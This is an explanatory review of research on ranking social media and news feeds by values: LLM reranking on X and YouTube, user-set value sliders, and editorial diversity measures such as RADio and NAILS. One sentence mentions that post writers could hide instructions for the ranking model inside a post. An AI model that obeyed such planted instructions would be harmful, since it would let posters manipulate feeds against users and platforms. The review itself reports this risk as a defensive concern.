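The demoted posts had passed X's moderation, and the researchers named healthy democratic debate as the value they had in mind. The ranking therefore fits the definition of a positive value objective, even though it works by pushing posts down. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University, explaining that the team was wary of censorship concerns.

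But the X experiment fits the definition only narrowly. The extension treated all posts with fewer than four components alike, so it left a proposal for a compromise and a mild sneer in whatever order X had chosen. The mock feed made finer distinctions because it sorted all the posts by total score. Even there, a proposal for a compromise can't score better than a photo of a cat, since both can get the minimum of 8.

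"Less hostility" describes what these rankings promote more accurately than "democracy" does. Less hostility is a value in its own right, but it can conflict with others. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be appropriate in the face of injustice and that protest is a critical part of politics. A furious post by someone the police have beaten could score high on several components. Jia and colleagues suggest balancing several values in the ranking, so that a low score on one does not decide a post's position by itself.

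### Scoring posts or ordering a list

A score for each post fits easily into the ranking formulas that platforms already use. The platform can calculate the score once and reuse it for every reader. It can also change how much the score counts without changing the language model's instructions. Outsiders can check the scores against human ratings. Researchers have since scored posts for basic human values in a similar way, with weights that users set.

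Using a language model may be expensive on a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day, but Jia and colleagues suggest using its ratings to train a smaller model that costs less to run. They also warn that writers could attack the system, for example by hiding an instruction to the model in a post.

However, a model has to see the whole list to judge its variety. A designer can give it a person's recent history and all the candidates, then ask for an order that is relevant, varied and free of extreme material near the top. The model must balance these aims itself, and there are no published weights to show how. It also has to rank again for each person and each new list.

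### Reordering YouTube's recommendations

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this second method on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (June 2026, since revised). Their data began with American adults' browsing records from 2021 to 2022. For an earlier study, researchers had used automated accounts to watch the same videos in the same order and recorded up to 30 sidebar recommendations after each one.

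The team used these records to build 9,848 overlapping sessions from 97 people. Each session contained ten watched videos, the recommendations that followed and the next video the person watched. The team kept only sessions with plenty of political or social content. The models read only short summaries of the videos' transcripts.

The team gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8) two instructions. The first was to rank videos only by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. The second was to also broaden the range of topics and political views while keeping the list relevant, and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos, which the paper calls problematic.

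The main results cover right-leaning viewers, because the data contained too few left-leaning sessions for stable estimates. Each number in the table is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of another kind. A value of 0.50 means the ranking neither favors nor disfavors such videos.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personalize only | With the added aims |
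|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the next video watched | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| On the person's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Problematic, GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Problematic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Problematic, Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

With the first instruction, all three models produced more relevant lists but also favored videos that shared the viewer's politics (0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.50 for YouTube). The top ten covered a narrower range of political views. Two of the models also ranked problematic videos higher, mainly for people who had already watched such material.

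With the second instruction, all three models ranked problematic videos lower than YouTube had, but they also lost most of the gain in similarity to the next video and about half of the gain on topics. The request for political variety only undid the narrowing that the first instruction had caused, and the models' top ten were not detectably more varied than YouTube's.

Ghasemian and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked the videos by a simple numerical measure of how similar their content was to what the person had watched. This method beat all three language models on relevance and promoted problematic videos more strongly than any of them (0.68). The problem comes from matching people's history closely, and a language model has the advantage that a designer can tell it to do something else as well.

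### How much did the safer lists cost?

Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the second instruction produces less relevant lists than the first, but that these lists still match or slightly beat YouTube's. This is too favorable to the language models, because the main test scores lists on similarity of content, which YouTube isn't trying to maximize. In the 1.1% of sessions where the next video the person watched was among the recommendations, YouTube ranked it well above chance. No viewer saw the reordered lists, so the paper doesn't establish that people would watch or enjoy them as much as YouTube's.

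The labels for problematic content, which came from GPT-4o-mini, are also rough. Measured against human labels for 300 videos, the model had a precision of 62% and a recall of 88%, so about 38 of every 100 videos it flagged were not problematic, and it missed about 12 of every 100 that were. Before a third person settled their disagreements, the two people who labeled the videos agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance), which suggests the category itself is unclear.

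Random mistakes of this kind would make the measured effects look smaller than they are. Mistakes shared by the model that labels the videos and the models that rank them are more worrying. If they all mistake a heated but ordinary political speech for extremism, the ranking will demote it and the evaluation will count that as a success. The differences in the table are large enough that labeling errors probably don't explain them all, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

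### What an instruction leaves open

The same instruction produced different rankings from different models. When it asked only for personalization, GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote problematic videos, while the other two models did. In a separate test, Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly asked the models to favor partisan content, and Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. They suspect that similar built-in limits affected Sol's behavior in the main test, though they couldn't observe this. A platform that replaced its model could change its feed's politics even if it kept the same instruction.

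Models can also follow criteria that nobody wrote down. In one experiment, the team built artificial viewing histories in which every video covered one subject from one extreme political side. The models had to choose between videos on the same subject from the opposite side and videos on other subjects from the same side. For abortion and immigration, they favored videos on the same subject. For elections, they tended to favor videos from the same political side, although the instruction did not mention politics. The simple similarity measure favored videos on the same subject in all three cases.

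Scoring rules have gaps too, as the polite proposal to close polling stations shows, but anyone can find them by reading the rules and trying a few posts. The researchers found the preference for one political side on elections only because they designed an experiment to look for it. A platform that ranks by written instructions would need to run such experiments regularly and whenever it changed the model.

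### Do platforms rank their main feeds this way?

The transformer in X's published ranking for "For You" only predicts what users will do. Meta's account of Facebook Reels and YouTube's help pages also describe predictions based on behavior and survey answers. None of these descriptions includes a written instruction telling a model which values to favor.

A platform could use a language model to label posts at an earlier stage without publishing the instructions it gives the model. On X, the closest public equivalent to such instructions is the list of weights.

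## Value sliders on X: users set the weights

In the X and YouTube experiments, researchers wrote the criteria that the language models applied. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose instead. It shows them a slider for each of 19 basic human values and reorders posts from their own X feeds as they move the sliders.

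### Nineteen values on a circle

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined them as goals that hold across situations and guide the life of a person or group. The first version of the theory, from 1992, had ten values. The refined version has 19, which researchers measured with a questionnaire given to 6,059 people in ten countries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues simplified some of the names for their sliders:

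| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

Schwartz places the values on a circle. Neighboring values, such as caring and equality, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Someone who cares strongly about tradition, for example, will sometimes have to give up some independence. Ranking a feed involves similar conflicts because only one post can come first, so the team wanted a set of values that makes the conflicts explicit.

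### From sliders to a ranking

The language model GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and scores the post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values at once. A 0 means that the post does not support the value, and a 6 means that it strongly reflects it. The model's instructions contain definitions of the values and two posts that the researchers had scored by hand. Each slider runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more) in steps of 0.25. Then:

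ranking score = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the post's score on value i, and wᵢ is the user's weight for that value. X's own formula is also a weighted sum, but it adds up predicted actions, and the company sets the weights. If two posts tie, the one that X ranked higher goes first. The formula doesn't otherwise use predicted engagement, but engagement still strongly influences the results because every post comes from the user's "For You" feed.

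Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the formula with two users, Jeanne and Jeff, who want opposite things. The table pairs them with two invented posts. In one, a woman thanks a neighbor for driving her mother to every hospital appointment. In the other, a lawyer announces that she has made partner and now runs a team of twelve.

| | Caring | Responsibility | Achievement | Power | Jeanne's total | Jeff's total |
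|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanne's weights | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | | |
| Jeff's weights | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Hospital post | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Promotion post | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | −8 | 8 |

Jeanne sees the hospital post first, and Jeff sees the promotion post first. If Jeanne later decides she wants to hear about her friends' successes and raises her achievement weight from −1 to 0.5, the promotion post's score rises from −8 to 1.

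### What a weighted sum can't express

Suppose Jeanne likes success best when it comes with kindness, as when a nurse accepts an award and thanks the night shift. She has three posts to rank. One scores 6 on achievement and 0 on caring, another scores 0 and 6, and the nurse's post scores 3 on both. If a is her weight for achievement and c is her weight for caring, the totals are:

- Achievement only: 6a
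- Caring only: 6c
- The nurse's post: 3a + 3c

The nurse's total is always halfway between the other two. Her post can tie with them if a = c, but no setting puts it ahead of both. To rank it first, the formula would need an extra term for the combination of values, and 19 values make 171 possible pairs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give a related example of a user who wants posts to express societal security and caring only when they are political. They kept the weighted sum because people can understand it and platforms already use it.

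The scoring scale also gives a 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it. A post mocking a religious festival and a photo of a cat both score 0 on tradition, so a user who turns tradition up to 1 can't rank the mocking post below the cat photo. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), which looked at Reddit, used a different rule: "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it." Its annotators then marked separately whether the sentence supported or violated the value. A slider that used both labels could distinguish the mocking post from the cat photo.

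### Do the model's scores match people's?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters. The model did worse than a single person on only three values: novelty, pleasure and achievement.

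This is a low bar, because people disagree a great deal about which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the ratings were made, gives the example of a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" Its raters all agreed that it strongly expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took it as a reminder not to jump to conclusions about other people, and others saw little of that.

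Across all the posts, the rank correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.201. Between a person and GPT-4o without extra training, it was 0.165. Training GPT-4o on posts that people agreed about raised this figure to 0.294, and adjusting its scores to each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. Rank correlation penalizes small differences heavily here, since most posts express few values and a small change in one score can reorder many of the others. Epstein and colleagues use it only to compare methods.

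Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post. Two people who both set caring to 1 may therefore disagree about which posts express caring, and a system that scores posts the same way for everyone will suit one of them better.

### Can people recognize the feed they asked for?

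The team's first experiment, in March 2025, tested one value at a time. A browser extension collected posts from the X feeds of 141 Americans, who also filled in a 57-question survey of their values. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabeled feeds of 20 posts. One was in X's order, and the other started with posts expressing one of the participant's most important values. Participants then said which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

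Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, and 36.8% of participants were right all four times, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time. They recognized caring and equality about 90% of the time, independent actions 62%, and respect 47%, which is no better than guessing. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain than others. X's ranking may also already favor values such as novelty, so raising their weights makes less difference.

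When people rated single posts, they disagreed more about caring than about almost any other value, yet they easily recognized feeds ranked for caring. A feed of 20 posts gives them more evidence, so they can notice the overall difference even when they are unsure about several posts.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set their own weights. Some could change only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all 19. Participants watched their feed change as they adjusted the sliders. Then, in four rounds with new posts, they had to pick out the feed ranked by their settings.

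| Experiment | Correct choices | Share who could tell, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|
| One value, chosen by the survey | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider changed | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider changed | 61.5% | 23% |

The last column assumes that in each trial a person either recognizes the feed or guesses, and that half of the guesses are right. On that assumption, people who combined several values could recognize the resulting feed in fewer than one trial in four.

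Recognition dropped when people changed several sliders instead of one, but it did not fall significantly further as they changed more. The team had not planned to compare one slider with several, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The team also tested whether participants were simply spotting X's usual order by replacing X's feed with a randomly shuffled one for the groups with one slider and with all 19. The results were similar.

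People did not find the task significantly harder with more sliders, though some who had all 19 said there were too many options. Some who had fewer complained that they had to leave out values they cared about.

### What people chose

Most of the 47 people who could move every slider gave more weight to the values that mattered to them personally. The correlation between their settings and their survey answers averaged 0.39 and was positive for 94% of them. The paper also reports that people tended to give similar weights to neighboring values on the circle. The correlation for this is weak (−0.15), and it should be positive under the paper's own definition of distance, so either the definition or the sign is probably wrong.

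The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% in a random shuffle. The formula ignores engagement except to break ties, so we would expect a low correlation even if people were happy with X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values that users want to see.

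The team also measured how strongly each value appeared in X's engagement feeds, counting posts near the top more heavily. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. Pleasure (8.86) and novelty (7.13) were the strongest. When people set their own weights, posts expressing self-transcendence gained the most.

These figures describe what was in the feeds, but they don't show that the ranking caused it. People may post more about having fun than about equality, and the team did not compare the feeds with a chronological one. GPT-4o also did worse than a single human rater on three values, including pleasure and novelty, but the gap between personal and social values is probably too large to be entirely measurement error.

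### Alexandria and the values that no post can show

Nineteen sliders leave out many things that people want from a feed, such as humor. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) started from 145 candidate values in six existing lists. Three were general lists from psychology, and the other three covered values for recommender systems (by Stray and colleagues), what Reddit users value in their communities, and ways people interact on the Chinese platform Weibo.

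The team first removed values that a model could not judge from a single post. A value stayed if it described the content of a post, a reader could identify it from that post alone, and it did not depend heavily on personal taste. "Compassion" passed. "Control over your recommender" failed because it describes a platform, "diversity of content" because it describes a list, and "personal preferences" because it differs for each reader. This step left 111 values.

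The team then labeled posts from 100 people's X feeds and merged values that often appeared in the same posts, with a correlation of at least 0.6. For example, they merged "happiness" into "cheerful". Merging made the library easier to use, but values that appear together can still mean different things. The final library had 78 values.

The first step cut the Reddit list the most, from 29 values to 9. Researchers had built that list by asking 212 Reddit users what they valued about their communities, and much of what they named, such as the size of a community, can't appear in a single post. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy. One table lists it as dropped because checking facts requires more than the post itself, but another includes it in the final library.

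A library built this way can mislead users about what they are choosing between. They can ask for more wisdom, humor or tolerance, but not for variety or a say in how the system works. Kolluri and colleagues leave values that apply to a whole list of posts to future work, because a browser extension can't see all the posts that X considered.

In an experiment with 257 X users, those with access to the full library set weights for about half of its values in a ten-minute session. They also chose more specific values than people who had only one of the six lists. When "equality" was on that one list, people gave it an average weight of 0.50. In the full library its average weight was 0.07, perhaps because people could choose "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy" instead.

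### Expressing a value and fostering it

Both systems rank posts by the values they express. Epstein and colleagues define value expression as how far a post "expresses attributes associated with a given value". This differs from fostering a value, which means leading readers to hold it more strongly or act on it more often.

A runner's photos of every medal she wins express achievement but may discourage new runners who see them. A dry notice about where to give blood may score 0 on caring and still bring in a hundred donors. A furious demand for equality may score 6 on equality and leave readers less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees.

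People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. In Alexandria's full library, 41% of participants turned the slider for "a world at peace" down and 39% turned it up. Presumably few of those who turned it down opposed peace, and some may have expected posts about peace to be mostly about war.

Neither Jahanbakhsh and colleagues nor Kolluri and colleagues ran an experiment that could show whether a caring feed makes people more caring. Such an experiment would need to resemble the one on partisan hostility by Piccardi and colleagues, but with a measure of what people do afterward.

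How much this matters depends on why someone turns a value up. A user who sets caring to 1 because they enjoy kind posts gets what they asked for, even if the posts don't change them. A platform that turns up caring for everyone to make society kinder needs evidence that the posts change readers, which a classifier's scores can't provide.

### Recognizing a feed and being better off with it

Recognition is a sensible first test, because sliders are pointless if people can't see the sliders' effect. But people can recognize a feed and still dislike it. Someone might set equality to 1 and pleasure to −1, correctly identify the resulting feed, and not want to read it.

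Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had people use the sliders for a single session and say they can't predict the effects of long-term use. In Alexandria's interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list of values, but the interviews covered too short a period to show whether people's lives or their time on X improved. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether people would eventually go back to the engagement ranking.

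A feed can also suit its user but be bad for others. People's values are related to their politics, so a conservative who turns up tradition and a liberal who turns up equality may see less and less of each other's views. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one user can move a value away from what others see, or adding posts that express opposing values but that many people still appreciate. Either remedy would override some of the choices that the sliders were meant to give users.

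### Few people change the settings

The participants in these experiments moved sliders because researchers paid them to. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most of the platforms at the 2023 workshop, at most a few percent of users adjusted their ranking with anything other than the follow button. They also cite a 2022 study that estimated that 1% to 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Platforms have tried explaining the controls to new users, prompting people to use them, and attaching them to every post. One platform found that such methods could increase use up to tenfold, but if only 1% of users had used the controls before, most people still wouldn't use them.

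Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on from the start.

The second figure also means that 65% of people switched like counts back on, so many people will change a setting if they dislike the result enough. But if the two groups were otherwise similar, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting they were given. Neither 0.72% nor 35% is therefore a good estimate of the share of people who prefer hidden like counts.

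The slider system defaults to X's own ranking. If a user leaves all 19 sliders at 0, every post scores 0 and the feed stays in X's order. If few users move the sliders, as is usual with such controls, a platform could offer them and leave nearly everyone's feed unchanged. Setting the caring slider to 0.5 by default would change nearly every feed, but the platform could no longer say that users had chosen the value.

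A small group's choices can still improve everyone's ranking, as they did through Facebook's model of dismissed posts. Some people exploit this by reporting or blocking posts they want ranked lower, and some platforms limit how much reports and blocks count.

### Asking for a feed in words

Language models also let users describe the feed they want. Jeanne could write that she likes hearing about success when the person shares the credit, a preference the sliders can't express. She could also ask for variety, if the system gives the model the whole list.

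But users often fail to foresee gaps and borderline cases when they describe the feed they want, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Someone who asks for "no politics" may not have considered whether that includes a local school closing. The team built an interview that helps people find such gaps, then used the answers to make feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets users install their own ranking. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from descriptions they had written themselves. This is better evidence of benefit than recognition, because it measures what people liked. However, the study compared two custom feeds, not a custom feed with an ordinary one.

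People also need to be able to correct the result. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built another Bluesky system and tested it with seven people, then tested an expanded version with ten more. Participants used broad controls to set a direction, reactions to single posts to refine it, and filters to remove content. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check and repair what the system had done mattered more. The finding is tentative because there were so few participants, but it fits the slider experiment, where extra sliders did not feel significantly harder to use but people often failed to recognize the combined effect of several.

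Large platforms have so far been more cautious. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram brought its "Your Algorithm" feature to the main feed in June 2026. The feature lets people choose topics that interest them, based on what they have done in the app. They can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Later that month Instagram was testing new ways to reach the controls, but Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests still didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

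Choosing topics is different from choosing values. A person who asks for more football may get a tribute to a retired coach or abuse aimed at a referee. Kolluri and colleagues worry that a library of values could fill up with narrow subjects until it was no different from a topic filter.

In September 2026, Jonathan Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta introduced MySky, a smaller project that goes further. It is a feed that anyone with a Bluesky account can inspect and change (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

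There is little public data on how many people use these newer controls. Some participants at the 2023 workshop hoped that an assistant taking requests in ordinary language would reach people who ignore settings pages. Others doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences, and noted that the assistant would need enough information about each post to act on their requests.

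## News publishers: ranking toward an editorial mix

Variety is a property of the whole list, so sliders that score posts one at a time can't produce it. Newspaper editors deal with this problem whenever they put together a front page.

Other values depend on what the whole audience sees. Suppose a newspaper shows half its readers ten stories about politics and the other half ten stories about sport. The two subjects get equal space overall, but no reader sees a mix, and the two halves have no stories in common. If everyone instead gets the same five stories on each subject, the overall shares don't change, but people can discuss the same events. An editor who wants a shared public agenda therefore has to compare readers' lists.

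The law requires public service media to work by values that include universality, independence and diversity, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022). A BBC team wrote in *Recommenders with Values* that recommendations "are in effect editorial choices at scale".

### Four democratic ideas of a good mix

What counts as a good mix depends on what news is supposed to do for a democracy. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, used theories of democracy to describe four kinds of recommender:

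| Model | The citizen's main role | What the recommender favors |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | To choose freely and vote | What the reader wants, plus the main political issues near elections |
| Participatory | To take an active part in public life | What citizens should know, with the main viewpoints in proportion |
| Deliberative | To weigh opposing arguments | Different viewpoints in equal measure, in a calm tone |
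| Critical | To notice who goes unheard | Marginalized voices, often in a provocative tone |

Under the liberal model, it is acceptable for a reader to get only celebrity news, provided they chose it freely. A participatory recommender would nudge the same reader toward some political news. Filter bubbles can even be useful under the liberal model, because they may help experts deepen their knowledge. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" and that publishers can pursue their democratic mission in different ways.

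*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned the four models into software requirements. Under the participatory model, for example, readers should see the same topics but not necessarily the same articles. A nurse and an economist could both read about the health budget, one in a plain explainer and the other in a technical analysis.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that research on news recommenders relies mostly on liberal and deliberative democratic theory and often ignores agonism, which treats political conflict as a lasting and valuable part of democracy. An agonist editor could find a page of balanced, reasonable articles misleading if the people involved are bitterly opposed.

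### Measuring the distance from a reference

Recommender research usually measures diversity by how different the items in a list are from each other. By that measure, a list with a recipe, a football result and a horoscope does very well. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, instead compare the list with a reference that the publisher has a reason to care about. They propose five measures:

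| Measure | What it compares | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or how hard the text is to read | The reader's own history |
| Fragmentation | News events | Other readers' lists |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | All available articles |
| Representation | Political actors mentioned | All available articles |
| Alternative voices | People from minority and majority groups | All available articles |

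If P holds the shares in the reference and Q the shares in the list, the distance between them is:

D = √[H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

Here H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) is the entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. D is 0 when the list matches the reference and 1 when the two have nothing in common. Whether a high score is good or bad depends on the publisher's aims.

Suppose that a large party gets 80% of the party mentions in a day's articles and a small party gets 20%. A participatory publisher wants the list to reflect those shares, a deliberative one wants equal shares, and a critical one wants to reverse them. The table shows how far three lists are from what each publisher wants. Each list has ten articles, and each article mentions one party.

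| Large party / small party | Participatory (80/20) | Deliberative (50/50) | Critical (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The first list is perfect for the participatory publisher and the second is perfect for the deliberative one.

RADio's standard reference for representation is the pool of available articles, which here is split 80/20, and a critical publisher is supposed to look for a high distance from it. But the third list, which leaves out the small party altogether, is further from the pool (0.33) than the equal list is (0.27). The distance doesn't show which party is over-represented, so it is safer to measure from the shares the publisher wants.

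Order matters too, because people look mostly at the top of a list. RADio gives the article in first place a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If the equal list puts all five articles about the large party first, that party gets 78% of the weight, and the list is nearly as lopsided as the pool.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measures on data from Microsoft's news site. Four systems trained to predict clicks had fragmentation scores of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.94 for a random selection. The team considered these systems the better fit for a participatory publisher, which wants low fragmentation. But the scores are close to the maximum of 1, so different readers' recommendations still had few news events in common.

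Some of the measures rely on crude data. When the software recognizes a person's name but can't match it to a Wikipedia page, it counts that person as a minority voice, so it would count a local dentist but not a famous campaigner for minority rights. The team calls its data processing an imperfect approximation. It offers the scores as a tool for developers and doesn't set a threshold at which a list counts as diverse.

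### From an editor's target to a ranking

RADio evaluates a finished list, while calibration methods change the list to bring it closer to a target. The target was originally the user's history, so someone who had watched 80% romance and 20% action should get roughly that mix instead of only romance. CaliRec, a 2018 method, builds the list one item at a time, weighing relevance against how closely the list matches the target. A publisher can replace the user's history with its own target, and CaliRec then steers every reader's list toward that mix.

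Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, set the target for the audience as a whole. The team includes staff of the company that publishes the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, and it calls its method NAILS. The method adjusts an existing model's predictions without retraining it:

new probability = p(i | u) × [t(c) / p(c)] / Z(u)

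Here p(i | u) is the predicted probability that reader u chooses article i. The article belongs to category c, whose current share of all predicted choices is p(c) and whose target share is t(c). Dividing by Z(u), the sum of the adjusted values over all articles, makes the reader's probabilities add up to 1 again.

The rule follows from assuming that a category can grow or shrink without changing each reader-article pairing's share of it. If news should be twice as common, every pairing of a reader with a news article becomes twice as common. Because p(i, u | c) stays fixed, the new probability of a pairing is p(i, u | c) × t(c), which equals the old probability times t(c) / p(c). Dividing by the reader's total gives that reader's probabilities.

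Suppose a newspaper has two readers who visit equally often. News should rise from 20% to 40% of choices, and entertainment should fall from 80% to 60%. The method multiplies every news article's probability by 40/20 = 2 and every entertainment article's by 60/80 = 0.75.

| | News before | News × 2 | Entertainment × 0.75 | Sum | News after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 0.60 | 0.525 | 1.125 | 53% |
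| Bo | 10% | 0.20 | 0.675 | 0.875 | 23% |
| Average | 20% | | | | 38% |

Neither reader ends up at 40%, because the target applies to the audience. Anna still gets more news than Bo, as she did before.

The average also falls slightly short of the 40% target. It would reach the target exactly if Anna made 56% of the visits, as the formula implies when news becomes more popular. But the ranking can't change who visits, so Kruse and colleagues keep each reader's share of the audience fixed and accept an approximate result. A strength setting between 0 and 1 mixes the old and new probabilities.

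### Probabilities are not yet a list

The publisher still has to choose which articles to show. Suppose there are ten news articles and ten entertainment articles, equally attractive within each category. After the adjustment, Anna has a 5.3% chance of choosing each news article and a 4.7% chance of choosing each entertainment article. If the site shows each reader the ten articles they are most likely to choose, Anna sees only news. Bo's chances are 2.3% and 7.7%, so he sees only entertainment.

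Before the adjustment, both would have seen only entertainment. News has gone from 0% to 50% of what the paper shows, much closer to the 40% target, but each reader's page has only one category. If the site instead draws articles at random according to their probabilities, Anna gets about five news articles and Bo about two.

### The test on Ekstra Bladet's data

Kruse and colleagues tested both versions on data from more than a million Ekstra Bladet users. They chose ten articles from the 155 candidates in each of 200,000 samples and compared their mix of categories with two targets. The editorial target used the category shares in the candidate lists, which editors had curated. The other gave every category an equal share.

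The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, another measure of distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. The first and third columns give the average distance for individual readers' lists. The others give the distance for all the lists pooled together. The figures for the three methods use the best strength setting the team found for each.

| Method | Editorial, per reader | Editorial, whole audience | Equal shares, per reader | Equal shares, whole audience |
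|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.80 | 0.277 | 4.87 | 1.450 |
| NAILS, highest scores | 3.42 | 0.054 | 3.16 | 0.066 |
| NAILS, random draw | 2.03 | 0.003 | 2.51 | 0.014 |
| CaliRec | 0.50 | 0.241 | 0.03 | 0.010 |

When the target was the editors' preferred mix, CaliRec came much closer to it for individual readers than the version of NAILS that shows the highest scores (0.50 against 3.42). Across the whole audience, that version of NAILS came closer, and CaliRec hardly improved on making no adjustment. When the target was equal shares, CaliRec came closer than that version of NAILS both for individual readers and across the whole audience.

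Part of the explanation may be that a list of ten articles can't include a fraction of one. If opinion should have 3% of the space, each reader should get 0.3 opinion articles. A method that gives everyone nearly the same mix has to give most readers either none or one, so most lists err in the same direction. Random drawing gets the overall share right, but about three lists in four then contain no opinion, which strongly affects the average per reader.

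NAILS targets the audience as a whole, so the audience columns are the fair test of it, and it does well there. But a newspaper that wants every reader to get a balanced page should prefer CaliRec. NAILS could achieve its good overall figure with readers like Anna and Bo, some reading only news and others none, which a deliberative editor would consider a failure.

Moving toward the editorial target also slightly improved predictions of what readers would click for both methods, with NAILS a little ahead. Moving toward equal shares generally made them worse. One possible explanation for the improvement is that readers can click only on what the site shows them, so a ranking closer to the editors' usual mix would also predict clicks better. All of the predictions were weak, which is common in news. *D-RDW* (2025), which used data from the same newspaper, describes news as a difficult domain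 for prediction.

Kruse and colleagues didn't report accuracy for the random draw, the version that matched the audience targets best. The test replayed old data, so no reader saw the new lists. The team calls for live tests of the long-term effects.

### Why category shares are a thin proxy

The editorial target records what Ekstra Bladet's editors put into the candidate lists, which is some evidence of what they value. But editors also choose articles to attract readers and fill space, and they can publish only what their reporters have written. Copying the resulting shares preserves the newspaper's habits, including any its editors would like to change.

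Categories also leave out most of what editors care about. NAILS multiplies every crime article's score by the same number, whether the article exposes a corrupt police chief or repeats a press release about a stolen bicycle, so it never changes the order of two articles in the same category. A page with the right share of news could still present only one party's view of a single event, get the facts wrong, or miss the most important story of the day.

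A live test on the Dutch news site NU.nl shows that category labels reveal little even about variety. In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) divided the site's users into four groups for two weeks in January 2025. One group got the ordinary personalized lists. For another, the system took the best article from each of the site's six topics in turn. For the other two, it started with twice as many articles as it needed and repeatedly removed the one whose text was most similar to the rest. These two groups differed in how the software represented the text. The table shows the more successful of the two.

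| | Ordinary list | One topic after another | Different texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common number of topics in five articles | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average similarity of the texts | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Share of recommendations clicked | 11.61% | 10.74% | 11.91% |

Picking articles from each topic in turn produced lists with as many topics as possible, but the texts were almost as similar as before. Articles about the same celebrity, for example, can appear under general news, sport and culture. Picking articles whose texts differed from each other reduced the similarity much more and also raised clicks.

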